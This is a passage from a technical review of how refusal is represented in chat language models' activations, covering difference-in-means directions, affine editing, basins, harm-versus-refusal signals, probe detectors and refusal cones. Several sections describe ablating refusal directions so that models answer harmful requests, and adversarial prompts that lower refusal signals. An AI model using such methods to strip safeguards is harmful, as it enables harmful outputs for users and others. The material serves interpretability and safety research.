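Either version is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, however far from it. An activation a thousand times longer than any that text produces still counts as accepted if it lies on the accepting side, although the model might well write gibberish from it.

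The probe and the sign of the projection can also disagree. In the three-number example, the refusal direction is $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the harmless mean $(1, 1, -2)$ projects to −1 and the harmful mean $(4, 1, 2)$ projects to 4. If the two groups are equally large and spread equally in every direction, the best cut-off is halfway between the means, at 1.5. A probe with this cut-off would classify an activation that projects to 1 as harmless, but the sign rule, which puts the boundary at zero, would group it with the refusals.

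### Why a linear subspace rarely fits

A linear subspace has to pass through the origin, but activations tend to lie away from it. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) highlighted earlier findings that language models' activations are offset from zero in a consistent direction. A cloud of points some distance from the origin therefore describes accepted activations better than a linear subspace does.

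An affine subspace, which is a linear subspace shifted by a fixed vector, avoids the problem. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) defines even the refusal subspace this way. It subtracts the mean benign activation from each harmful prompt's activation, $\rho_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}$. The subspace contains every point that can be reached by adding a linear combination of the individual differences' deviations from their average to that average.

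*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is an exception because it treats benign activations as filling a linear subspace. Its defence adds a refusal vector only when a request is malicious. It changes an activation $h$ to $h + \lambda \Delta h$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\Delta$ is a matrix that should map every benign activation to zero and every malicious one to the refusal vector $r$. Benign activations map to zero only if the rows of $\Delta$ lie in their null space, the set of vectors at right angles to all of them.

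Suppose every benign activation in the three-number example lies on the plane through the origin that contains $(1, 1, -2)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. The vector $n = (2, 0, 1)$ is perpendicular to this plane. Suppose the method adds $\Delta h = \frac{n^\top h}{10}\, r$ to each activation $h$. For the harmless mean, $n^\top h = 2 - 2 = 0$, so nothing changes. For the harmful mean, $n^\top h = 8 + 2 = 10$, so the method adds $r$.

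However, the sheet is not an acceptance region. It contains the origin and $(-1, -1, 2)$, the reverse of the harmless mean, and we have no reason to think the model would answer with its activations at either point. Sheng and colleagues need only benign activations to lie on the sheet, so other points on it don't have to be acceptable. Real activations only come close to such a sheet, so the method aims for a *nearly* zero change on benign prompts.

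The orthogonal complement of a refusal subspace is too broad to define acceptance, and it also excludes typical accepted activations. It is the set of activations with no component in the refusal subspace, and directional ablation sends every activation there. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and a single refusal direction, the complement has 4,095 dimensions. Most of what it contains has nothing to do with answering requests, and much of it may be activations that no text produces. The harmless mean in the example projects to −1, so it lies outside the complement, which contains only activations that project to exactly 0.

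The following table applies four possible rules to activations on the line through the two group means, assuming each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Rule for counting an activation as accepted | Projection −6 | −1 (harmless mean) | 0 (harmful mean after ablation) | 4 (harmful mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within two standard deviations of the harmless mean | no | yes | yes | no |
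| On the harmless side of the cut-off at 1.5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Negative projection on $\hat{r}$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| In the orthogonal complement of $\hat{r}$ | no | no | yes | no |

### The affine account of refusal

Ablating the harmful mean gives $(1.6, 1, -1.2)$, which is still a distance of 1 from the harmless mean. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that researchers had no good reason to expect ablation to reach the harmless mean. Ablation treats the zero vector as the state in which a behaviour is absent, but a network's usual level of a behaviour need not be "none", and its usual activations are often far from zero.

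Marshall and colleagues therefore measure refusal from a reference point $v_0$. They write an activation $v$ as

$$v = v_0 + (v - v_0)_{\perp} + \alpha r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{r^\top (v - v_0)}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

where $(v - v_0)_\perp$ is the part of the displacement at right angles to $r$, and $\alpha$ is the amount of refusal. With $v_0 = 0$, $\alpha$ is a linear function of the activation. With any other reference point it can also have a constant term, which makes it an affine function.

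In the example, $r = (3, 0, 4)$ and $\lVert r \rVert^2 = 25$. The value of $\alpha$ measured from the origin is −0.2 for the harmless mean and 0.8 for the harmful mean. Measuring from the harmless mean instead changes these values to 0 and 1, which are much easier to interpret. On this scale, an ablated activation has $\alpha = 0.2$, which is four-fifths of the way back from the harmful mean to the harmless one.

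Affine concept editing sets $\alpha$ to a chosen value on this scale. Its formula follows from requiring edited activations to match the harmless mean along $r$ when $\alpha = 0$ and the harmful mean when $\alpha = 1$. Activation addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so the result depends on the activation's original component along $r$. Adding $r$ moves the harmless mean from −1 to 4 and the harmful mean from 4 to 9.

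Whether the error in plain ablation matters depends on where the groups lie. In the example, ablation leaves the activation on the harmless side of the halfway cut-off, so it would probably suppress refusal despite missing the harmless mean. Something similar may explain why ablation worked in all 13 models Arditi and colleagues tested. But if the harmless mean projected to −20 and the harmful mean to −15, the gap would be the same, and setting the projection to zero would move an activation at the harmful mean 15 units further in the refusal direction, three times the distance between the groups.

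Marshall and colleagues found that ablation failed badly on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ablation changed the model's activations so strongly that it produced nonsense, while the affine edit left its text coherent. This is good evidence that zero can be the wrong target, though it comes from a single model with an unusual architecture.

The evidence from the other models is less clear. Marshall and colleagues tested ten models, editing one layer near the middle of each and using Llama 3 70B to judge refusals. In Llama 3 8B, refusal followed $\alpha$ more closely than it followed the strength of activation addition. Control was best when $\alpha$ went slightly outside the range 0 to 1, so the two means were not quite the right end points. They also chose the layers by looking at the steered replies, which makes the results hard to reproduce. When Siu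 and colleagues later compared plain and affine edits across several model families, neither was consistently better.

The harmless mean is one of several reference points in use. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) also sets the refusal component to its harmless average instead of zero. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a "neutral offset", the mean activation of prompts whose refusal score is close to zero. This places the reference point on the boundary between refusing and complying.

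Changing the reference point changes projections and angles but not the difference in means, because subtracting the same $v_0$ from both means leaves $r$ as it was. In the example, the harmless and harmful means are almost orthogonal when measured from the origin (cosine similarity 0.09) but exactly opposite when measured from their midpoint, $(2.5, 1, 0)$ (cosine similarity −1). A claim that accepted and refused activations are "orthogonal" or "opposite" is therefore hard to interpret without a reference point.

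### Basins in activation space

Ellipses and flat boundaries are shapes that researchers impose on the data. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for boundaries in the way the model itself transforms its activations. They started from an activation $x$ and moved it along a circle around the origin, which keeps its length constant:

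$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert \left(\hat{x} \cos\theta + u \sin\theta\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length one and $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Finlayson and colleagues passed every point on the circle through a few layers and measured how fast the output moved as $\theta$ changed. In regions where the output moves slowly, which they call basins, the layers squeeze nearby activations together. Regions where it moves fast act as barriers between basins.

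In Llama 3 8B Instruct, many token positions had two basins along the refusal direction. Activations from the model's answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one, and activations from its refusal of a harmful question lay in the other, the refusal basin. Moving a single activation, at the first token of the reply to the sky question, into the refusal basin made the model refuse to answer. The activations at later tokens then tended to fall in the refusal basin too.

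If this picture is right, the acceptance region has a natural boundary, and steering works by moving an activation across it. But the evidence that this applies to refusal is thin. It consists of maps for a few example replies, with no refusal rates. At some positions, the second basin was shallow or missing.

The numbers come from a different task, steering Llama from English into Chinese. Choosing a separate strength for each token to land in the Chinese basin produced Chinese tokens 77.9% of the time on an unfamiliar type of text, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest but fits the idea that a vector can be too long as well as too short. Overshooting a basin could also explain why stronger steering sometimes led to *more* harmful answers in Siu and colleagues' experiments. Finlayson and colleagues did not run the corresponding test for refusal.

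### A separate signal, or the absence of refusal?

A model might represent that a request is fine to answer, or it might answer unless something makes it refuse. Comparing refused prompts with accepted ones cannot distinguish these possibilities, because in both cases the vector from the refused group to the accepted group is the refusal vector reversed.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) built a "helpfulness vector" from harmless questions by subtracting the average activations over a refusal from those over an answer to the same question. In preliminary experiments on one model, Vicuna 13B, the vector was inversely related to both harmfulness and refusal. The inverse relationship with refusal follows almost automatically from how they built the vector. The one with harmfulness is more informative, but either two linked signals or a single axis running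 from "harmful, refuse" to "harmless, answer" would produce it.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, held harm fixed by testing a small Qwen model on 70 harmful prompts under the same conditions. The model refused 41 and answered 29. The difference in means between these groups separated them with an AUC of 0.648, while a full linear probe reached about 0.85. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

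A direction for harm scored 0.640, about the same as the difference in means. The groups are small, so each of these figures is uncertain by about ±0.13. The best single direction from a search over layers and token positions reached 0.727, but this score is biased upward because it is the maximum of many attempts. Adding the difference in means to the model's activations did not restore refusals either.

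Kwon's comparison shows that the difference in means is a poor choice of direction here, probably because the activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to the decision. It does not quite support Kwon's conclusion that no single direction carries the decision and that the signal is spread over many, because a linear probe with two labels also scores activations along one direction. The probe's result still matters for acceptance regions because, if it holds up on more prompts, something in the activations separates answering from refusing beyond how harmful the request is. In SmolLM2, a small model that refuses less consistently, the full probe had no advantage over the best single direction.

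Neither study can show whether acceptance has its own signal, because both compare answering with refusing. Adding a third group, such as ordinary text that contains no request, would help. If acceptance is only the absence of refusal, accepted requests should resemble that text along any direction that controls the decision. If acceptance is a separate signal, accepted requests should differ from the text in a way that refused requests do not.

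For now, the simpler explanation is that acceptance is just the absence of refusal. In the training sequence that Jain and colleagues describe, a model first learns to do what users ask and then learns to decline some requests, so answering is the default. The compliance basin in Llama 3 fits this explanation, but it would fit a separate acceptance signal equally well.

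## Does the refusal direction represent harm or the decision to decline?

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a refusal direction found by difference-in-means could represent the harm in a request, the decision to decline it, or a mixture. Adding or ablating the vector doesn't show which of these it represents. If a model refuses because it represents a request as harmful, changing either that representation or the decision itself will change how often it refuses.

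More prompts of the same kind don't separate harm from refusal either. Suppose harm moves an activation 3 units along one axis and refusal moves it 4 units along a perpendicular axis. If harmless requests that the model answers are at $(0, 0)$, harmful requests that it refuses are at $(3, 4)$. The difference in means is $(3, 4)$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the harm axis and 0.8 with the refusal axis, however many prompts are averaged. Separating the axes requires harmful requests that the model answers, at $(3, 0)$, and harmless requests that it refuses, at $(0, 4)$.

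### Four groups and two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected all four groups using requests without adversarial wording. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last post-instruction token, where the prompt ends. Both positions come at or after the end of the request, so in principle attention could supply the same information to both.

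They first computed the centres of the two groups on which a model behaves as intended: harmful requests that it refuses ($c_{\text{ref}}$) and harmless requests that it answers ($c_{\text{acc}}$). They then checked which centre the activations of the two misbehaving groups were closer to. One version of the score for an activation $h$ is

$$s(h) = \cos(h, c_{\text{ref}}) - \cos(h, c_{\text{acc}})$$

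which is positive when $h$ is more similar to the refused harmful requests. The nearer centre depended on the token position, as Zhao and colleagues found:

| Group | Tends to be closer to, at the last instruction token | Tends to be closer to, at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model answers | refused harmful requests | accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless requests that the model refuses | accepted harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

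Activations therefore cluster by harm at the end of the instruction and by behaviour at the end of the template. The clustering shows which influence is stronger at each position, but not that the other is absent. In the two-axis example, a harmful request that the model answers is 3 units from the accepted centre and 4 from the refused centre. The groups in that example cluster by behaviour, even though harm still moves every harmful request by 3 units.

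The longer account of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another objection. A model may refuse a harmless request because it misclassifies the request as harmful. Activations at the last template token could therefore represent the model's final assessment of harm, including its mistakes, and still cluster by behaviour, so the clusters alone cannot rule out this explanation.

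Zhao and colleagues also looked at the other template tokens and the tokens just before them, and the last instruction token was the only one that sorted both misbehaving groups by harm in every model. That token varies between requests and might be a question mark in one and a noun in another, so some of the variation at this position comes from the token itself. The template tokens don't have this problem.

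### Two directions from one set of prompts

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the same difference taken at a position after the instruction. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *HARC* that both directions can be extracted from the same prompts, and they do so with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The four groups show what each position mainly tracks, but both directions still come from comparing harmful with harmless requests, which mixes harm with refusal.

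Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the directions represent different things, because attention can write information along a new direction when moving it between tokens. Two nearly orthogonal vectors at different positions could therefore represent the same thing.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much the token position matters in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harm direction at the instruction token had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction further downstream. When both directions came from the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977, because the contrasts used to compute them overlapped. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the finding that refusal is "harm-loaded" at that token as close to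 a tautology.

The angle also changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in layers 20 to 28. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer of a multilingual model. However, it compares the harm direction with the change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal, which is a different quantity, so the two results need not conflict.

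Chua and colleagues also tried a contrast that separates harm from refusal better. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers that the model gave with its refusal direction ablated, and answers to harmless requests. Write the averages as $\bar{h}_{\text{refusal}}$, $\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{benign}}$. Up to length, the new directions are

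$$v_{\text{refusal}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad v_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}$$

The refusal contrast keeps the harmfulness of the requests fixed, and the harm contrast compares only replies in which the model complies. At layer 27, each new direction pointed roughly the same way as its counterpart from the prompt and was nearly orthogonal to the other concept. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis.

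This is the best geometric evidence for two separate signals, but it has two weaknesses. Chua and colleagues focus on layer 27 because the separation is clearest there. Ablation also removes the component along the prompt's refusal direction from the harmful answers, so the way the researchers produced those answers may partly explain why the two refusal directions match.

### The reply inversion task

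Zhao and colleagues found that adding either direction makes Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so refusal counts do not distinguish the directions. Their reply inversion task changes what the model should say about a harmful request.

The experimenters take a request, such as making a cake, and put it into a sentence about what the user wants. They then ask whether the request could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a bomb. They then steer the model and see whether the answer changes. The authors' slides give these examples:

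| Intervention | Cake (unsteered answer "No") | Bomb (unsteered answer "Certainly") |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" | not shown |
| Subtract the harmfulness direction | not shown | "No" |
| Add the refusal direction | "No" | "No" |

In an ordinary chat, a stronger representation of harm and a stronger tendency to refuse both make "I'm sorry" more likely. Here, a stronger representation of harm should make the model answer "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should make it answer "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should change the answer about the cake to "Certainly" and leave the answer about the bomb unchanged.

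For the refusal direction, the bomb is a more informative case than the cake, because a vector with no effect would also leave the answer about the cake at "No". Both results for the harmfulness direction in the table could occur if the vector simply made "Certainly" more likely than "No". But the same vector also makes models refuse ordinary harmless requests, and a push towards agreement should do the reverse. The case for a harmfulness direction therefore depends on both experiments.

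The task gives less clear evidence of what the refusal direction *does* represent, because a model that answers "No" to a question about harm is still answering it. A reader made this point in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the authors confirmed that the "refusal rate" they plot for this task is the share of "No" answers. They think the direction mostly encodes a signal to output refusal words. They expect that without the forced choice, the model would sometimes decline outright and sometimes give an answer similar to "No".

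A third possibility is that the refusal direction represents a negative reply of whatever kind fits the context, rather than harm or the decision to decline. In the yoga example from Arditi and colleagues, the steered model explained that yoga could be dangerous. This explanation is poor evidence that steering changed the model's assessment of yoga, and so poor evidence against the third possibility, because a model that has already begun to refuse tends to continue with a reason for refusing.

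### Repeating the test on newer models

Reblitz-Richardson found a clear harm signal in GPT-OSS-20B. The measure was $d'$, the distance between the averages of two groups in standard deviations:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

The gap between the groups was 5.01, wide enough for a simple cut-off to sort nearly all requests correctly if the groups follow bell curves. The harm direction came from matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Matching the requests this way removes much of the difference in topic.

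The causal evidence was weaker. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies in the reply inversion task and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. In a stricter test on Llama, Reblitz-Richardson compared the harm direction with random directions, all scaled to the same length. The harm direction then flipped no replies and pushed the model slightly towards judging requests as safe. A long enough vector can disturb a model whatever it represents, so the original 23% is little evidence that the direction represents harm. In this study, only the Qwen2.5-14B result still supports the causal claim.

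The results on Qwen2 and the older Llama models still stand, but this makes the harmfulness direction less well established than the refusal direction, which has passed causal tests in many more models.

### What refusal depends on

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, some part of the network has to connect them. Reblitz-Richardson studied how much of a model's moral knowledge feeds into refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The moral subspace in this study is the span of three directions, each the difference in means between morally loaded and neutral texts from a different dataset.

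The harm direction lies mostly outside that subspace. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (entirely inside), the overlap was 0.18 in GPT-OSS and 0.11 in reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Chance would give about 0.04. The overlap was larger in OLMo-3, at 0.46, so the separation is less sharp in that model.

OLMo-3 was also the subject of the main causal experiment. It used matched requests with opposite moral verdicts and a technique called interchange patching, which replaces part of one request's activation with the corresponding part from its twin. Let $E_r$ be the resulting change in a readout $r$, either the projection on the refusal direction or the projection on a direction for moral judgement. The transfer

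$$R_r(k) = \frac{E_r(\text{patch limited to } k \text{ moral dimensions})}{E_r(\text{full patch})}$$

is the share of the full effect that $k$ moral dimensions reproduce.

| Moral dimensions in the patch | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Patching more dimensions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Patching the harm direction alone gave a transfer of 0.33 to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and not on the model's broader moral knowledge.

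The negative part of this conclusion is better supported than the claim that refusal depends on harm. With a transfer of 0.33, about two-thirds of the effect on refusal comes from something other than the harm direction. The sample was also small, with 42 pairs for refusal, and the 95% interval for one overall measure of the gap between judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39. The experiment also measured projections, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, so the experiment provides little evidence about the model's behaviour.

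In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral dimensions transferred to refusal at 0.85 and to judgement at 0.79, while the harm direction alone transferred to refusal at 0.59. Ablating the model's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on 48 moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random ablations left it near 75%. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the refusal direction changed accuracy no more than ablating random directions did. Llama's refusal direction is thus partly tied to moral judgement, and the question of whether it represents harm or the decision to decline may have no clear answer for that model. Qwen2.5-7B's results fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion.

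A base model, which has only been through pre-training, has not yet learned to refuse, but researchers can still compute the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. If the refusal direction mainly represented harm or topic, it should resemble this earlier vector. In OLMo-3, the cosine between the two was only 0.155, compared with 0.757 for the moral subspace before and after later training. This suggests that later training mostly creates the refusal direction. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the refusal direction is taken from a template token, and pre-training does little to make a model collect information about the request there.

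Representations of harm appear earlier in training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harm directions taken from the model late in pre-training can modestly steer the finished chat model. Directions taken after the later training stages steer it much more effectively.

### Using the harm signal as a detector

A signal of harm that persists when refusal fails could help catch harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the cluster its activation at the last instruction token belongs to. It performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier. The largest reported gap was on harmful requests that use persuasive arguments. With activations from Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of these correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

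A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on those requests, because they were all harmful. But Latent Guard was also especially good at recognising harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not just flagging requests indiscriminately.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests and found that the harm signal stayed largely unchanged. They interpret this to mean that such training changes how a model responds to harm more than how it represents harm. However, the result would look much the same if the signal tracked topic and wording, because a model that has learned to comply still has to represent what the request is about. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) likewise found that harmfulness directions stayed more stable than refusal-related ones over multi-turn conversations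 in three models.

Chua and colleagues found that one kind of adversarial prompt lowered the refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B while the harm signal stayed high, and another kind lowered the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed high. Both led the model to answer. The second result is hard to explain if the refusal signal represents the decision to decline. Either something else must also contribute to the outcome, or the projection at that layer comes too late to affect it. Chua and colleagues responded with a training method that couples the two directions.

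### What "the model believes the request is harmful" can mean

Zhao and colleagues say a model has an "internal belief" that a request is harmful if the request's activation falls into the same cluster as those of harmful requests in the dataset. This resemblance could come from the harm itself or from anything else those harmful requests have in common.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show how serious that problem can be. Their probes for telling malicious prompts from benign ones were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets, but accuracy often fell sharply on other datasets. The accuracy of a probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% when the malicious prompts came from HarmBench instead of the training dataset. On the original datasets, a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

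Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B that had scored 99.5% on the original AdvBench prompts classified only 20.6% of these rewrites correctly and labeled the rest malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the rewrites, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had mostly learned the phrasing of prompts in safety datasets.

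These results do not directly refute the harmfulness direction, because Wang and colleagues mostly used the last token and the last layer, and a trained probe can rely on different features from a difference in means. Zhao and colleagues also found that, at the end of the instruction, the representations of harmless requests that models refuse cluster with those of other harmless requests. If the models refused them because of alarming words, the signal at that position is not just a response to those words. Reblitz-Richardson's matched pairs are also some evidence that the signal reflects more than wording, though the pairs still differ in vocabulary.

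A stronger meaning of "belief" would require the model to use the signal. In the reply inversion task, changing the signal changed both what the models said about harm and whether they refused. This evidence of use, which a probe cannot provide, justifies describing Qwen2 and the older Llama models as having a representation of harm. The control failed on Llama 3.1 8B, so the same may not hold for every chat model.

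In everyday use, believing that something is harmful also means being able to recognise the harm under a new description and to change one's mind when the circumstances change. To test for this, researchers can check whether the signal changes when a request's wording stays fixed but the context makes it dangerous or safe, and whether it holds steady when the same harm is described in very different words. Until the signal passes both tests, "the model knew the request was harmful and answered anyway" is best read as a statement about where an activation fell relative to two groups of prompts.

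## Can several different directions each control refusal?

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but other directions might do equally well. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found many, some at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and the evidence that these directions control refusal is good. They also claim that several of the directions act through separate mechanisms, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

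### Searching for a direction by its effects

Wollschläger and colleagues require a refusal direction $r$ to have two properties. Monotonic scaling means that the model's probability of refusing must rise steadily as $r$ is added to the activations with greater strength. Surgical ablation means that removing the activations' component along $r$ must make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The condition on harmless requests excludes vectors that stop refusals only by damaging the model.

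With difference-in-means, researchers compute a vector from activations and only then check whether it controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues instead built this check into the search, using gradient descent. They started from a random vector and kept the model's weights fixed. At each step, they ran the model with the current vector added or ablated and measured how far the outputs were from what the two properties require. They then calculated how a small change in each coordinate would affect that error, and moved the vector slightly in the direction that reduced the error fastest. They also added a penalty, based on the KL divergence, whenever ablating the vector changed the model's replies to harmless requests.

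Ablating the resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and in most models the new directions were slightly better at inducing refusal. They also had smaller side effects. The table shows scores on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which ablation had lowered the scores of Arditi and colleagues' models the most.

| Model | No intervention | Difference-in-means direction ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
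|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

On average, the optimised direction reduced the loss in TruthfulQA accuracy by 40%. Part of the loss therefore came from the particular vector and could be avoided while still suppressing refusal. This fits the suspicion that difference-in-means also picks up topic and wording. But every model still lost accuracy, and some improvement was to be expected because the search explicitly penalised changes to harmless replies.

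### From one direction to a cone

A concept cone extends the search to several vectors at once. Wollschläger and colleagues look for orthogonal basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every nonzero combination $\sum_i \lambda_i b_i$ with $\lambda_i \ge 0$ has both refusal properties. If negative coefficients were allowed, the vectors' effects could cancel. Suppose that adding either $b_1$ or $b_2$ raises the log-odds of refusing by 4, and that the effects combine linearly. Adding $(b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ then raises the log-odds by about 5.7, but adding $(b_1 - b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has no effect.

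In a good cone, the basis vectors and their mixtures all control refusal. At each step, the search therefore evaluates random mixtures as well as the basis vectors. It evaluates the basis vectors separately because they lie at the edges of the cone, where control tends to fail first.

To test a finished cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it,

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i b_i, \qquad s_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2 = 1,$$

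with every part of the cone equally likely. They ablated each direction separately and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests. The worst samples are the most informative, because the claim is about the whole cone. If all 256 directions worked, one could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the cone fails.

Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. However, the weakest sampled directions had much less effect as the number of dimensions grew, with a steep decline at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B. Many directions in the larger cones therefore seem to control refusal, but perhaps not all. Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it. In the Qwen 2.5 models, nearly all sampled directions induced refusal when added, even in the larger cones.

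Within the Qwen 2.5 family, control over refusal declined faster in the small models than in the large ones as more directions were added. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model, leaves room for more distinct refusal directions. Width alone can't explain the difference, since five vectors at right angles fit easily into 1,536 dimensions. Perhaps small models have fewer directions that can change refusal without disturbing something else.

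Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reran the cone search on Qwen 2.5 7B and three Qwen 3 reasoning models, ablating one, three or five directions together. Ablating five directions instead of one increased the proportion of harmful requests that the models answered. The increase was only 3 to 5 percentage points in three of the models, and 11 points in Qwen 3 8B. The extra directions that Winninger found with a different method had larger effects when ablated, but most of them barely induced refusal when added to Qwen 3 8B's activations. Wollschläger and colleagues' definition requires a refusal direction to induce refusal as well as suppress it.

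*From Directions to Cones* (2025) applied the method to true and false statements and also found cones, though without meaningful labels for the basis vectors. This kind of search may find cones for many behaviours, in which case their existence reveals little about refusal in particular. Refusal cones can still be useful. For example, *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses a model's refusal cone as a reference to preserve during later fine-tuning.

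### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

Orthogonal directions do not necessarily act independently across layers. Ablating a direction $v$ within a single layer leaves the activation's projection on an orthogonal direction $r$ unchanged. But later layers compute new values from the ablated activation, so removing the component along $v$ can change what they write along $r$.

Suppose an activation has the value $a = 3$ along $v$ and $b = 2$ along $r$. A later layer leaves $a$ alone and changes $b$ to

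$$b' = b + \max(0,\, a - 1)$$

Normally $b' = 2 + 2 = 4$. If we ablate $v$ first, $a$ becomes 0, the layer adds nothing, and $b' = 2$. Ablating $v$ therefore halves the signal along $r$, even though the two directions are orthogonal. The effect also depends on the prompt, because when $a$ is already 1 or less, the layer adds nothing and ablating $v$ leaves $b'$ unchanged. A linear layer that copied part of $a$ into $b$ would cause the same problem, but without this threshold.

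Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction and ran Gemma 2 2B on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. However, in *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) found that interventions on mathematical concepts became more isolated when they made the features of a learned dictionary closer to orthogonal.

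Representational independence is a stricter condition. Write $x^{(l)}$ for the normal activation at layer $l$ and $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ for the activation when $\mu$ is ablated throughout the network. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

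In other words, ablating one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other. The directions $v$ and $r$ in the example fail this test at the later layer. To find pairs that pass, Wollschläger and colleagues penalized changes in these cosines during their search. They applied the penalty only to the first 90% of layers, because applying it close to the output restricted the model's replies too much.

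The search found a direction that was close to independent of the difference-in-means direction and still controlled refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for further directions, each independent of all the earlier ones, and found five per model. Ablating these directions suppressed refusal more than ablating random vectors did, but the effect generally weakened with each new direction. Either the added constraints made the search harder, or the models have only a few such directions.

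### One mechanism can look like several

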